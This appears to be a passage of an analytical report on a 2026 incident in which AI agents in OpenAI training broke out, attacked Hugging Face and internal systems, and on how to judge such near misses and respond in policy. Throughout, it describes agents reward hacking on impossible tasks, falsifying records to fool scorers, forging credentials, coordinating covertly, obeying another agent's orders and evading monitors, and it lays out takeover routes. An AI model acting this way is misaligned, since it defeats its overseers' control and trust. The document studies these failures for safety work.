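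The new body would face practical problems that crash investigators don't. It would need staff who understand how companies train these models, and such people are scarce and well paid. It would need a lot of computing power and a secure place to run a dangerous model. It would also have to preserve the evidence quickly. Many of METR's transcripts had gaps because the agents' environments had reset, and agents with administrator rights could have altered other transcripts.

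Some of the most important evidence from July still exists. OpenAI says it moved the research model into restricted storage, so an investigator with the power to demand access and a safe place to run the model could do the experiments that METR could not.

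## Judging what a present failure says about a future catastrophe

Two experts can agree on every fact of an incident and still disagree about whether it was the beginning of a catastrophe or a freak accident. To find out where they differ, it helps to list the steps from the failure to the catastrophe, mark the ones that have already happened, and ask what would have to change for the rest to follow. Nuclear engineers have used this method for more than 40 years and can usually quantify the result.

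### How nuclear regulators judge a near miss

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the water supply that carries heat away from its reactor's cooling system. The pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck, and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the system was too full because of a misleading water-level reading, so they cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, in time to save the reactor. Eighteen months later nearly the same sequence of events melted about half the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

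| Step | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Main water supply fails | Yes | Yes |
| Relief valve sticks open | Yes | Yes |
| Operators cut back emergency cooling | Yes | Yes |
| Reactor is running near full power | No, about 9 percent | Yes, about 97 percent |
| Valve stays open for hours | No, about 20 minutes | Yes, more than two hours |
| Core melts | No | Yes |

Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that designed both reactors, warned in a February 1978 memo that the Davis-Besse sequence could have damaged the fuel if the plant had been at full power. He could see that three of the steps toward such damage had already happened and that the others depended on circumstances that might easily differ next time.

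The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a precursor as an event or condition at a plant that could damage the core if further failures occurred. In 1978, a review committee recommended that the NRC analyse precursors as they appeared. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up a programme to do so in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident.

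The central measure is the **conditional core damage probability**, which the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes as the probability of core damage given the disturbance that occurred and any equipment that failed with it. Analysts take those failures as given and assign all other equipment its usual probability of failing, even a pump that worked that day.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its main water supply. If the backup supply fails once in 1,000 times and the operators' last resort fails once in 10, the conditional probability is 1 in 10,000. If one backup pump is already out for repair, so that the backup supply fails once in 50 times, the probability rises to 1 in 500, even though the events of the day are no worse. The NRC would call the first case an "important" precursor, because it reaches 1 in 10,000, and the second a "significant"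 one, because it exceeds 1 in 1,000. The threshold for counting as a precursor at all is 1 in a million.

The programme's first report, Minarick and Kukielka's *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), covered 1969 to 1979. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, analysts screened 19,400 event reports, reviewed 529 in detail, and found 169 precursors, 52 of them significant. From these they estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 years of reactor operation. The regulator's main theoretical study, published in 1975, had put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor year, so the precursors suggested a risk at least 30 times higher. Three events, including Three Mile Island, contributed heavily to the estimate. Nearly all the other reports added little or nothing to it, and the same may well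 be true of AI incidents.

### Why AI has no such numbers

The probabilities in a reactor model come from long experience with similar pumps, valves and generators at plants that change slowly. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a failure rate measured on one model may not hold for the next, or even for the same model in another setting. Claude Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one in five of its runs in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. When Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, it found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into real systems or tried to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). Neither figure is the true rate, because the tasks, models and internet access all differed.

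AI safeguards are also less independent of one another than a reactor's pumps. If two monitors each miss one attack in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one attack in 100 will get past both. If both read the same chain of thought and are fooled by the same excuse, one in ten will. An agent, unlike a failing pump, might also look for the weakest safeguard. OpenAI drew this lesson from the July break-in and now assumes that agents will find any single gap and may attack the controls themselves.

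The worst problem is the lack of data on the last steps towards an AI catastrophe, which have never happened. Nuclear engineers could check their models against Three Mile Island. An AI analyst can list the steps, but would have to guess most of their probabilities.

### The steps after Hugging Face

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside researchers who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, has described how that kind of incident could lead to an AI takeover. In her scenario, agents set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company and protect it from the company's monitoring. They bring in more capable models as the company develops them, and end up running most of its work. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems.

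| Step | Did it happen by July 2026? | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pursue something their developer didn't intend | Yes | |
| They organise through an unapproved channel | Yes | |
| They take control of company systems | Yes, including a research cluster | |
| They hide this from people | Partly: they falsified records to fool an automated scorer | An effort to fool human investigators |
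| They keep running after the company tries to remove them | No, though keys from earlier agents let later ones back in | A goal that outlasts the task, and computing power that nobody can cut off |
| They shape the models that replace them | Not deliberately, as far as anyone knows | Access to training and a reason to use it |
| They run the company's AI development | No | Managers who hand over far more work and check little of it |
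| They gain power over governments or armed forces | No | Heavy dependence on the same systems |

Between three and four of the eight steps had occurred, but the probability of catastrophe depends on how likely the remaining steps are, not on the fraction completed. If each of the four remaining steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 16. At 1 in 10 each, it would be 1 in 10,000. Someone else could also divide the route into 5 or 20 steps and get a different fraction.

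The nuclear rule about luck is still useful here. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment, and METR couldn't identify why. Unless OpenAI can show that a safeguard stopped them and would do so again, an analyst should give OpenAI no credit for the stop.

### A scale for loss of control

To give policymakers something simpler than a list of steps, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for: scheming, deception, manipulation, self-preservation, acquiring resources without authorisation, competently pursuing a wrong goal, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. The warning level, from a baseline of zero up to five, depends on where and how often these behaviours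 appear.

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0 Baseline | None of the behaviours seen anywhere |
| 1 Low | Seen only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 Medium | Isolated cases in real use, or several research findings of the same behaviour |
| 3 High | Consistent patterns across real uses, or two or more of the behaviours together in one system |
| 4 Severe | Widespread cases in real use, three or more of the behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
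| 5 Emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

On 6 August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology placed the recent OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute cases at Level 2. It reasoned that the behaviour had moved from test environments into real systems and that all the cases involved agents acquiring resources without authorisation.

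Level 3 seems to fit better. In the British case, the think tank itself found three of the seven behaviours together: deception, manipulation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Under the scale's wording, two in one system are a sign of Level 3 and three in one case are a sign of Level 4. Mythos 5 had also edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which sounds like strategic concealment. Three weeks after the verdict, METR reported that agents had falsified records in the OpenAI case too. But all of these cases began in tests, so a strict reader could argue for Level 1. The scale also joins many of the signs with semicolons and "and/or", without making clear how many a case needs.

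The behaviours also vary greatly in importance. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code from programming assistants as the competent pursuit of a wrong goal, and the shutdown experiments as self-preservation, though confusion about the instructions can largely explain the results of those experiments. Ten such cases could put the world on the same level as ten attempts to evade monitoring.

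More fundamentally, the scale measures only what people have seen. Better monitoring would raise the level even if AI systems hadn't changed, and successful concealment would keep it down. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that by Level 4 the systems involved may already be in use at scale. The level is a reasonable way to tell a minister that something has changed, but it doesn't measure the probability of a catastrophe.

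### Means, motive and opportunity

In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether the four AI companies' internal agents could start a rogue deployment. It divided the question into means (the harmful actions an agent can take), motive (whether it might attempt them), and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the company's security and monitoring).

METR concluded that agents at that time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust, so a determined company could have found and removed them. Robert Wiblin left out the important qualifier "plausibly" when he introduced a podcast about the findings, telling his audience that AI models now have all three.

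This division is more useful than a warning level for deciding what to do. A rogue deployment needs all three elements, so a company can work on whichever is easiest to remove. The elements aren't fully separate, though, because an agent with enough skill can create its own opportunity by disabling a monitor.

The July break-in provides much stronger evidence about means and opportunity than METR had in March. The agents gained administrator rights at two companies and had been on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI stopped the test. But most of them weren't a rogue deployment by METR's definition, because OpenAI had started them. The software they left running on Hugging Face's servers came closer to meeting that definition.

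The events of July offer less evidence about motive than about any other element. The agents wanted to pass a test, and an agent with that aim has no use for a hidden deployment after the test ends. A longer task could give an agent such a use, even if its character stayed the same. If a company asks an agent to run a six-month research project, the agent has an ordinary reason to avoid interruption during that time.

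### More than halfway, or a rare confluence

Cotra wrote in late August that the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", a remark Platformer quoted. She was comparing it with the typical public example of reward hacking from six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or opened a file of answers. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together on projects that outlasted any one agent's run. Cotra thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could be enough to make agents try very hard to keep a hidden deployment going inside the company.

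OpenAI calls the same events "a rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It also notes that such attacks fell more than a hundredfold under the settings that customers use.

These two readings could both be right, because OpenAI is mostly describing how often today's products would do this, while Cotra is describing what the next generation of research models might do.

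OpenAI's word "rare" is still open to question, because the three ingredients aren't independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one run in ten has an impossible task, one in ten uses a very persistent model and one in ten contains messages from other agents. If these were unrelated, all three would occur together once in 1,000 runs. But persistent agents with impossible tasks explored their surroundings and created the messages themselves, so the first two ingredients would be enough. Those two would occur together once in 100 runs, or once in ten if a company trained all its models to be persistent. Companies that sell long-running agents have good reason to do that.

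The hundredfold reduction applies to one set of hacking tasks, and it doesn't show how many cases remain. A fall from 50 percent of runs to 0.5 percent would leave 5,000 cases in a million runs, while a fall from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent would leave ten. The reduction is also weak evidence about Cotra's route, which begins with research models that may run without those settings.

Researchers could test OpenAI's reading by removing one factor at a time. The reading would gain support if agents with solvable tasks almost never attacked infrastructure, however long they ran and whatever messages they found. Screening out impossible tasks would then remove most of the danger. The result would need to hold for other kinds of work and for other companies' models.

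Cotra's reading would gain support if agents began hiding from people as well as from automated scorers, if they planned for a time after their own task, or if a group of them survived a serious attempt to remove it. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers. Cotra says the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, though she thinks they easily could have if they had been worried about human investigators. But many agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, which looks like an aim that extends beyond one run.

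OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, which can support either view. The finding fits the idea that extreme test conditions caused the trouble, since some of the agents had far larger budgets than OpenAI's customers get. But if customers' agents get similar budgets in a year or two, those conditions will no longer be extreme.

Some researchers at Anthropic expect AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it pursues a wrong goal. Their "hot mess" paper, which Kinne (2026) describes in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, separates consistent errors, such as giving the same wrong answer 100 times, from scattered ones, such as giving 100 different wrong answers. They base their prediction on the finding that errors become more scattered as tasks get harder. Kinne objects that the method needs a known right answer, which open-ended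 work rarely has. The July break-in also fits the prediction poorly, because about 700 agents pursued much the same wrong aim for days on very hard tasks, though one case can't show which kind of failure will be more common.

### Updating on one incident

The disagreement can be made more exact with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

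The fraction in brackets is the **likelihood ratio**. In this example, the belief is that by the end of 2028 some AI company will have a rogue deployment it can't remove within a month, and the evidence is that an incident like the Hugging Face break-in happened in 2026. All the numbers below are invented. Each reader starts by giving the belief a 10 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 9.

| Reader | Chance of such an incident if the belief is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
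|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees an early stage of takeover | 60% | 6% | 10 | 53% |
| Undecided | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| Sees a rare accident | 6% | 5% | 1.2 | 12% |

For the undecided reader, odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, which is 25 percent. The reader who sees a rare accident barely changes their estimate because the incident seems almost equally likely in a dangerous world and a safe one. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, since an incident with a 6 percent chance in a dangerous world and a 0.6 percent chance in a safe one would also have a likelihood ratio of 10. Dismissing the break-in therefore requires arguing that it would probably have happened even if AI were on course to stay under control, not just that it was unusual.

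A reader can easily count the same evidence several times. Anthropic's incidents and the British one followed the Hugging Face case, but all three happened in hacking tests with the usual filters off and a way onto the internet, so they may share a cause. Once the reader knows about the first, the others are less surprising. If the undecided reader gave each of the three a ratio of 3, the ratios would multiply to 27 and the belief would reach 75 percent. With ratios of 1.2 for the second and third instead, the belief would reach only 32 percent.

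The description of the evidence should also include any details that point the other way. For example, an undecided reader might assign a ratio of 0.7 to the fact that the agents made little effort to deceive people, lowering the estimate from 25 percent to 19 percent.

### None in 698

People who doubt that AI is close to causing a catastrophe can point out that it hasn't caused one yet. The search of posts on X found 698 incidents of scheming-related behaviour, and none was catastrophic. If a share p of such incidents were catastrophic, and each incident were an independent draw, the chance of finding none in 698 would be (1 − p)⁶⁹⁸. The largest share that would still leave a 5 percent chance of finding none is

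p = 1 − 0.05^(1/698) ≈ 0.0043

So the catastrophic share is at most about 0.4 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the share were any higher, a search like this would have turned up at least one catastrophe more than 95 percent of the time. (Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer and is much easier to remember.)

On its own, the 0.43 percent bound would still allow more than one catastrophe a month. The successor to that search found 306 incidents in July 2026, and 0.43 percent of 306 is 1.3.

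The incidents also aren't independent, because many involve the same few models. If a model either has or lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, the number of models matters more than the number of incidents. With a hypothetical 20 different models, the bound would be 14 percent of models.

Even a perfect bound would apply only to systems like those in the sample. If none of the models behind the 698 incidents could have caused a catastrophe, the sample was certain to contain no catastrophes, whether or not the models' successors will be safe. The likelihood ratio in the previous calculation would then be 1, and the absence of catastrophes shouldn't change anyone's belief about the successors.

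Concealment also weakens the bound. A full catastrophe would be hard to miss, but the beginnings of one, such as a hidden deployment that is still running, could go unnoticed. Suppose the 698 include no such case, and that such a case is only r times as likely to be recorded as an ordinary incident, where r is less than 1. The upper bound on the true share of such cases then rises from p to p ÷ (p + r(1 − p)).

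| Chance of reaching the record, relative to an ordinary incident | Upper bound on the share of hidden beginnings |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.4% |
| One tenth | 4% |
| One hundredth | 30% |
| Zero | No bound |

A user's screenshot would almost never show a hidden deployment inside an AI company, so the last two rows are the relevant ones for the most worrying cases.

A larger search gives better evidence only about the kinds of failure it can detect. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. Taken at face value, that puts the rate of further cases below about one in 160 million. But the search first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses,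 and passed only 9.2 million transcripts, or 2 percent, to a Claude model for review. This filter was a sensible way to look for more break-ins, but it would most likely have discarded a transcript in which an agent quietly sabotaged something inside the company.

### What Anthropic's clean record proves

Anthropic relies partly on an absence of severe cases when it assesses its own models. In August 2026 it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour without the company knowing. One of its four reasons is the company's experience with earlier models. Its list of limitations includes the same two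 problems that undermine the bound from 698 incidents: abilities and tendencies might change suddenly in larger models, and models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

In METR's October review of that argument, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk as of July had been low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

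The review was fairly light, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. A deeper review might have raised or lowered confidence in the safeguards.

If the review is right, the absence of severe cases shows that models up to July 2026 were unable to do severe harm covertly, or at least had not yet done any that people noticed. It is very weak evidence that they were well aligned, just as a five-year-old's clean driving record doesn't show how the child will drive at 18. Safety that depends on limited ability lasts only until a sufficiently capable model arrives, so the practical question is how soon that will happen.

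### Checking the six-month forecast

In August, Cotra expected that within six months, by late February 2027, frontier agents would probably be capable of establishing a covert, persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company. She was forecasting only the ability to reach the first stage of her route to takeover, though some readers took her to mean a takeover within six months.

The evidence since then mostly makes the forecast look more likely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI progress at the company had sped up. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the central estimate as about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found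 most informative.

Concealment may be getting easier too. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November that its new GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Reading agents' reasoning is one of the main ways a company would discover a rogue deployment.

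Other evidence points to a slower timetable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private information than the October review, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. It also found that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Newer Claude models leave their test environments less often, but that is evidence about motive rather than capability, which is what the forecast is about.

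Defences have also improved, so a deployment that would have survived undetected in July might not survive now. After the break-in, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents ran, rebuilt the compromised cluster, and began reading more of its agents' reasoning.

The most direct test would be to instruct a company's best agents to set up a small hidden deployment, under the company's real monitoring but with a secure way to shut it down, and measure how long it lasts. This would measure the agents' means and opportunity without depending on their motive. In the spring, METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of the four companies in late 2026, which would be a good time to run the test. Without such a test, if February passes with no known hidden deployment, that won't show that Cotra was wrong, because agents may have the ability without using it,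 or a deployment may have gone undetected.

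## Getting from a documented case to a safety measure

Investigating an incident, however thoroughly, prevents future ones only if somebody changes how companies build, test or run AI. That change needs an identified cause, a measure that acts on it, somebody with the power to require the measure, and a test that would show whether the measure works, which public proposals often leave out.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had several causes, and they call for different measures.

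| Cause | Measure | Test of the measure | Who can require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal software store | Patch it and remove the shared login | Try the same attack again | OpenAI's security team |
| Training that rewarded cheating | Reward agents for stopping and reporting a broken task | Set new impossible tasks and count the agents that break out | OpenAI's research leaders |
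| Agents that obeyed other agents | Train them to check who may give orders | Plant a false order and count the agents that follow it | OpenAI's research leaders |
| Alerts that never reached senior staff | Fixed rules on whom to tell and who can stop a run | Unannounced drills | OpenAI's management and board |
| Outsiders' ignorance of the incidents in May | Mandatory reporting of internal incidents | Compare a company's logs with its reports | Legislators |

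OpenAI describes an example of the third cause, in which an agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's servers because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on.

A sensible measure can have little to do with the case people cite for it. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS six days after OpenAI's disclosure, calls for more alignment research, oversight of companies' internal models, mandatory incident reporting, and more money for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI gets about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart. Mandatory reporting has the clearest link to the case, because agents had been getting out for weeks before anyone outside OpenAI knew. More money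 for CAISI would have made no difference in July unless it also had access to a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

### Tasks with no honest solution

OpenAI trains its agents on a very large number of tasks, and some are broken. For example, a file may be missing, or the interface may lack a function the task needs. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to guarantee that every task can be solved as intended.

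Training a model on broken tasks teaches it to cheat if the scoring depends only on results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a result marked correct scores 1 point and anything else scores 0. On a hard but solvable task, honest work succeeds 30 percent of the time and cheating 10 percent, so training favours honest work. On a task that is broken and therefore impossible, honest work always scores 0 while cheating still averages 0.1 points, so cheating is the only behaviour that training can strengthen.

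Models can also learn to cheat on solvable tasks. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and comparing the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it reach the hidden copy, pasted the original into its answer and received a high reward. It had briefly wondered whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." This kind of cheating became more common during the training of the model behind most of the July attack.

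Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, suspected this connection before OpenAI published its report. He thought it might be key that the trouble began while OpenAI was training a new model. When an agent cheats successfully in training, it changes the model and so affects every later agent that runs on it, whereas cheating in an ordinary test spoils one result.

Developers can address this cause by rewarding agents for stopping. If correctly reporting a broken task earns 0.3 points, an agent gains more by reporting than by cheating, which earns 0.1. But the reward has to depend on the task really being broken. If an agent could earn 0.3 points for giving up on any task, it would have no reason to attempt the solvable task above, where honest work also averages 0.3, and it would learn to quit anything harder. Developers can plant some broken tasks themselves so that they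 know which reports are right.

OpenAI says it is expanding graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The best public evidence for this approach is still Anthropic's retraining of Claude Mythos 5 on impossible tasks, which made the model's reasoning moderately less biased. That result doesn't show how often the retrained model would break into systems.

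The evaluation also needs to change. OpenAI could keep the ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved, since a future model might solve some of them, but tell agents that some tasks may have no solution and give them a way to report a task as unsolvable.

OpenAI could test whether all this had worked by running the retrained model in a sealed copy of its research network with a few planted weaknesses. The impossible tasks should be of kinds that were not in the model's training, and some of the monitoring should be new to it too. Testers would count both the agents that went out of bounds and the solvable tasks that agents abandoned.

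The test would need many agents. If none of 300 agents broke out, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, which would mean 300 break-outs among 30,000 agents. If none of 30,000 broke out, the expected number among another 30,000 could still be about three. Even three would be too many without a secure sandbox, because in July a single agent found the credentials that started the attack on Hugging Face.

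OpenAI's leaders could order every part of this tomorrow. No American regulator can currently make them do it.

### What the July patch left in place

OpenAI had already tried fixing only the software when it rebuilt Artifactory on 5 and 6 July. The patch seemed to work at first, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on 6 July. About 35 hours after the last failed attempt, agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

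When the agents could no longer leave files on the server, they replaced their message board just as quickly by writing messages in folder names. On 13 July, agents used another weakness to steal Artifactory's signing key and forge new administrator credentials. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but it was still running the same models on the same impossible tasks, so the agents had as much reason as before to look for new ones.

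METR's Ajeya Cotra calls concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she says that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives are the same, will try their hardest to find the remaining holes. Patching the holes is still worthwhile, because an agent that tries to escape and fails does much less damage. OpenAI's plan includes changes to training and two independent layers of network isolation.

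### Eight criteria for a warning that works

Researchers have published eight criteria for an effective warning shot and used them to grade imagined events, such as an AI-assisted pandemic. The events of summer 2026 would score roughly as follows.

| Criterion | What it requires | Summer of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens at all | Pass |
| Timely | People can still prevent the larger disaster | Probably a pass, though AI progress is speeding up |
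| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Pass for people in AI, mostly a fail for the public |
| Sudden | Its effects arrive within a short time | Uncertain: the attack took days, the disclosures months |
| Unexpected | The audience hadn't foreseen it | Pass for most lawmakers, fail for safety researchers |
| Attribution | People see AI as the cause | Pass, because OpenAI said so itself |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Uncertain |
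| Response availability | A workable policy already has well-placed advocates | Pass for reporting and audits, fail for changes to training |

The lowest grade is for impression. In 2021 a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline led to fuel shortages and panic buying in the south-eastern United States, though the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. The Hugging Face break-in caused no similar public disruption, but according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

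From these grades, one would expect a strong reaction inside AI companies and a slower one from legislatures, which is roughly what happened. This is weak evidence for the framework, because anyone grading the summer's events now already knows the outcome, and eight unweighted criteria can fit almost any outcome. A fairer test would be to grade the next incident in its first week and write down a prediction of the reaction.

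The framework is right that harm alone doesn't produce action. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and governments have since done surprisingly little to prevent the next pandemic.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's own changes are the most clearly linked to the incident, because the company says it made them in response. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates agents with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

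Even here, the documented case doesn't fully explain the safety measures. OpenAI gives the abilities of its then-upcoming Astra model as a separate reason for the stronger safeguards, and says many of the alignment methods were in development well before July.

OpenAI later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. This is consistent with the stricter requirements OpenAI had announced in August, but the old requirements might also have stopped the model. OpenAI could show whether the change mattered by publishing the model's results against both sets of requirements. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

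### The letter from AI employees

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

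The letter is about AI automating AI research and does not appear to be a result of the break-in. Its text, which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces in full, never mentions the incident. Anthropic cited its own research on the subject from the month before when it endorsed the letter. The organisers had probably started before 21 July, since a week is very little time to agree on a text and collect 1,224 signatures. The incident may well have led more people to sign. One signatory from OpenAI wrote that recent events had shown that alignment needed more work than expected.

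Nate Soares, who also wants development halted, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He objected that its mention of "security measures" makes it sound as if ordinary precautions could contain self-improving AI.

Support for the idea grew in the following weeks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further than the letter and called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

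### Congress and the United Nations

The break-in led directly to the Senate inquiries. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on 9 September with 16 questions and a deadline of 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Two Democrats sent separate letters. Richard Blumenthal asked about agents using public websites to coordinate, and Chris Van Hollen wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have immediate access to information about OpenAI's models.

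Hawley wrote seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure but two weeks after METR's report, which he cited, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. That timing suggests the detailed investigation mattered as much as the original news. A second trigger came that same week, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, saying that the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety (Scripps News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*).

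Democrats take control of both houses in January, so Hawley will lose his chairmanship, but Congress will probably remain interested in AI incidents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the Democrats' plans for oversight. A new cross-party House caucus also intends to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond.

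Work on the FRONTIER Act began before the break-in was disclosed. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, but it grew out of a 269-page draft from 4 June, as Saxena (2026) recounts in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), only one of the six sponsors, Erin Houchin, explicitly mentions a model breaking out of its developer's test environment. The incident strengthened the case for the bill and perhaps won it more supporters.

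The bill would require risk plans, incident reports and outside audits from the largest developers. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Freedman and Hadfield's *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) supports the bill's licensed auditors, arguing that the public learned of the summer's failures only because companies chose to disclose them. That is true of Anthropic's incidents but not quite of OpenAI's, since Hugging Face had published its own account first. An auditor would have helped in May or June only if it had access to training runs and unreleased models.

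Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him. The new version would override only weaker state laws and require more incident reporting. Crowell & Moring expect divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Its connection to the break-in is the loosest of all, because so much had happened in the four months since July that nobody can say whether he would have made the same call without it. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to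 pursue the framework.

### How warnings go to waste

People can respond energetically to a warning and still draw the wrong lesson. Within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957, the US Congress passed a law that put billions of dollars into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Americans had concluded that they needed to go faster. The Hugging Face break-in could have a similar effect, because one obvious response to AI attackers is to build better AI defenders. OpenAI's technical report recommends this. That may be good advice for a hospital or a bank, but it doesn't address why the agents attacked.

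Organisations can also get used to a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Hot gas had been damaging the rubber seals in shuttle booster rockets since 1981, though the designers had expected no damage. Each time, engineers studied the damage and found grounds for calling it acceptable, and each safe return made the next flight easier to approve. In Vaughan's account, the engineers followed procedures, but the damage considered acceptable under those procedures gradually grew to include damage that would have alarmed everyone at the start.

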